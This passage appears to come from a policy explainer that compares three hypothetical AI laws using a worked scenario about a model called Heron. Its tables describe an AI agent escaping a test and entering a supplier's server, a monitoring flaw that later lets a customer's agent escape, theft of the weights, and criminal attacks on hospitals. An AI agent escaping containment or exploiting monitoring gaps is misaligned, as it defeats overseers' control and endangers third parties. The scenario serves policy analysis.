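| State safety laws | Can be stricter | Replaced by federal rules | Frozen |
| Public money | Research on safety tests | Enforcement of chip controls | Computing time for researchers |

Suppose Bigco finishes training a model called Heron at the start of week 1 and plans to release it at the start of week 7. Heron is very good at hacking, and about 1 in 10,000 attempts to get around its safeguards succeeds. In week 2, an agent running on Heron escapes from a test and enters a supplier's server. In week 4, an intruder uses a contractor's password to reach Heron's weights.

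| Week | Safety-first | Security-first | Innovation-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government tests begin, with assessors already on site | NSA tests begin | Bigco begins its own short tests |
| 2 | Bigco reports the escape; assessors find a flaw in its monitoring | Bigco tells the NSA, which treats the escape as minor | Bigco closes the hole and reports nothing |
| 4 | The intruder copies the weights in two hours | The cap slows the copying to nine days, and staff stop it on the second day | The intruder copies the weights in two hours |
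| 5 | Testers find the hacking skill and a way around the safeguards | Testers find the same problems | Bigco's tests miss the way around the safeguards |
| 7 | Repairs continue | Repairs continue | Bigco releases Heron on time |
| 8 | Repairs continue | Repairs continue | Criminals use Heron to attack hospitals; Bigco suspends its coding tools for five days |
| 9 | Bigco finishes fixing the safeguards and works on the monitoring | Bigco releases Heron | Bigco restores the coding tools |
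| 11 | Bigco releases Heron | No new incident | No new incident |
| 12 | No new incident | A customer's agent escapes because of the monitoring flaw | A customer's agent escapes because of the monitoring flaw |

If Heron adds 20 percent to Bigco's sales of $64 million a day, the four-week delay under the safety-first law costs Bigco about $360 million, and the two-week delay under the security-first law costs it about $180 million. Under the innovation-first law, Bigco loses at most about $65 million of Heron's extra sales during the suspension, plus whatever the hospitals win in court, and the hospitals and their patients bear the rest of the damage.

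The safety-first law produces the safest official release, but the thief has had Heron since week 4 and can train away its safeguards. Bigco's later repairs therefore protect people only from Bigco's own version. The security-first law prevents the theft, but it keeps the escape secret from people who might have recognized the flaw behind it. Different events would change the ranking. The safety-first law would have prevented the most harm if nobody had tried to steal the weights, and the innovation-first law would have been the cheapest if Heron had been harmless.

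Congress could combine the traffic cap from the security-first law with the tests and assessors from the safety-first one. Bigco could still release Heron in week 11 if the NSA and the assessors worked at the same time. If the NSA waited for the assessors to finish, the release would slip to about week 15. Giving researchers computing time would not delay the release. State law is the hardest part to combine, because Congress cannot both allow and forbid stricter state rules on the same subject.

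Timing could still undermine a well-designed combination of measures. Suppose a federal law displaced state law immediately but followed the FRONTIER Act's schedule for its own duties, and Bigco finished Heron three months after the law took effect. Bigco might then have no legal duty to prepare a safety plan, report incidents or undergo an audit when it released Heron.
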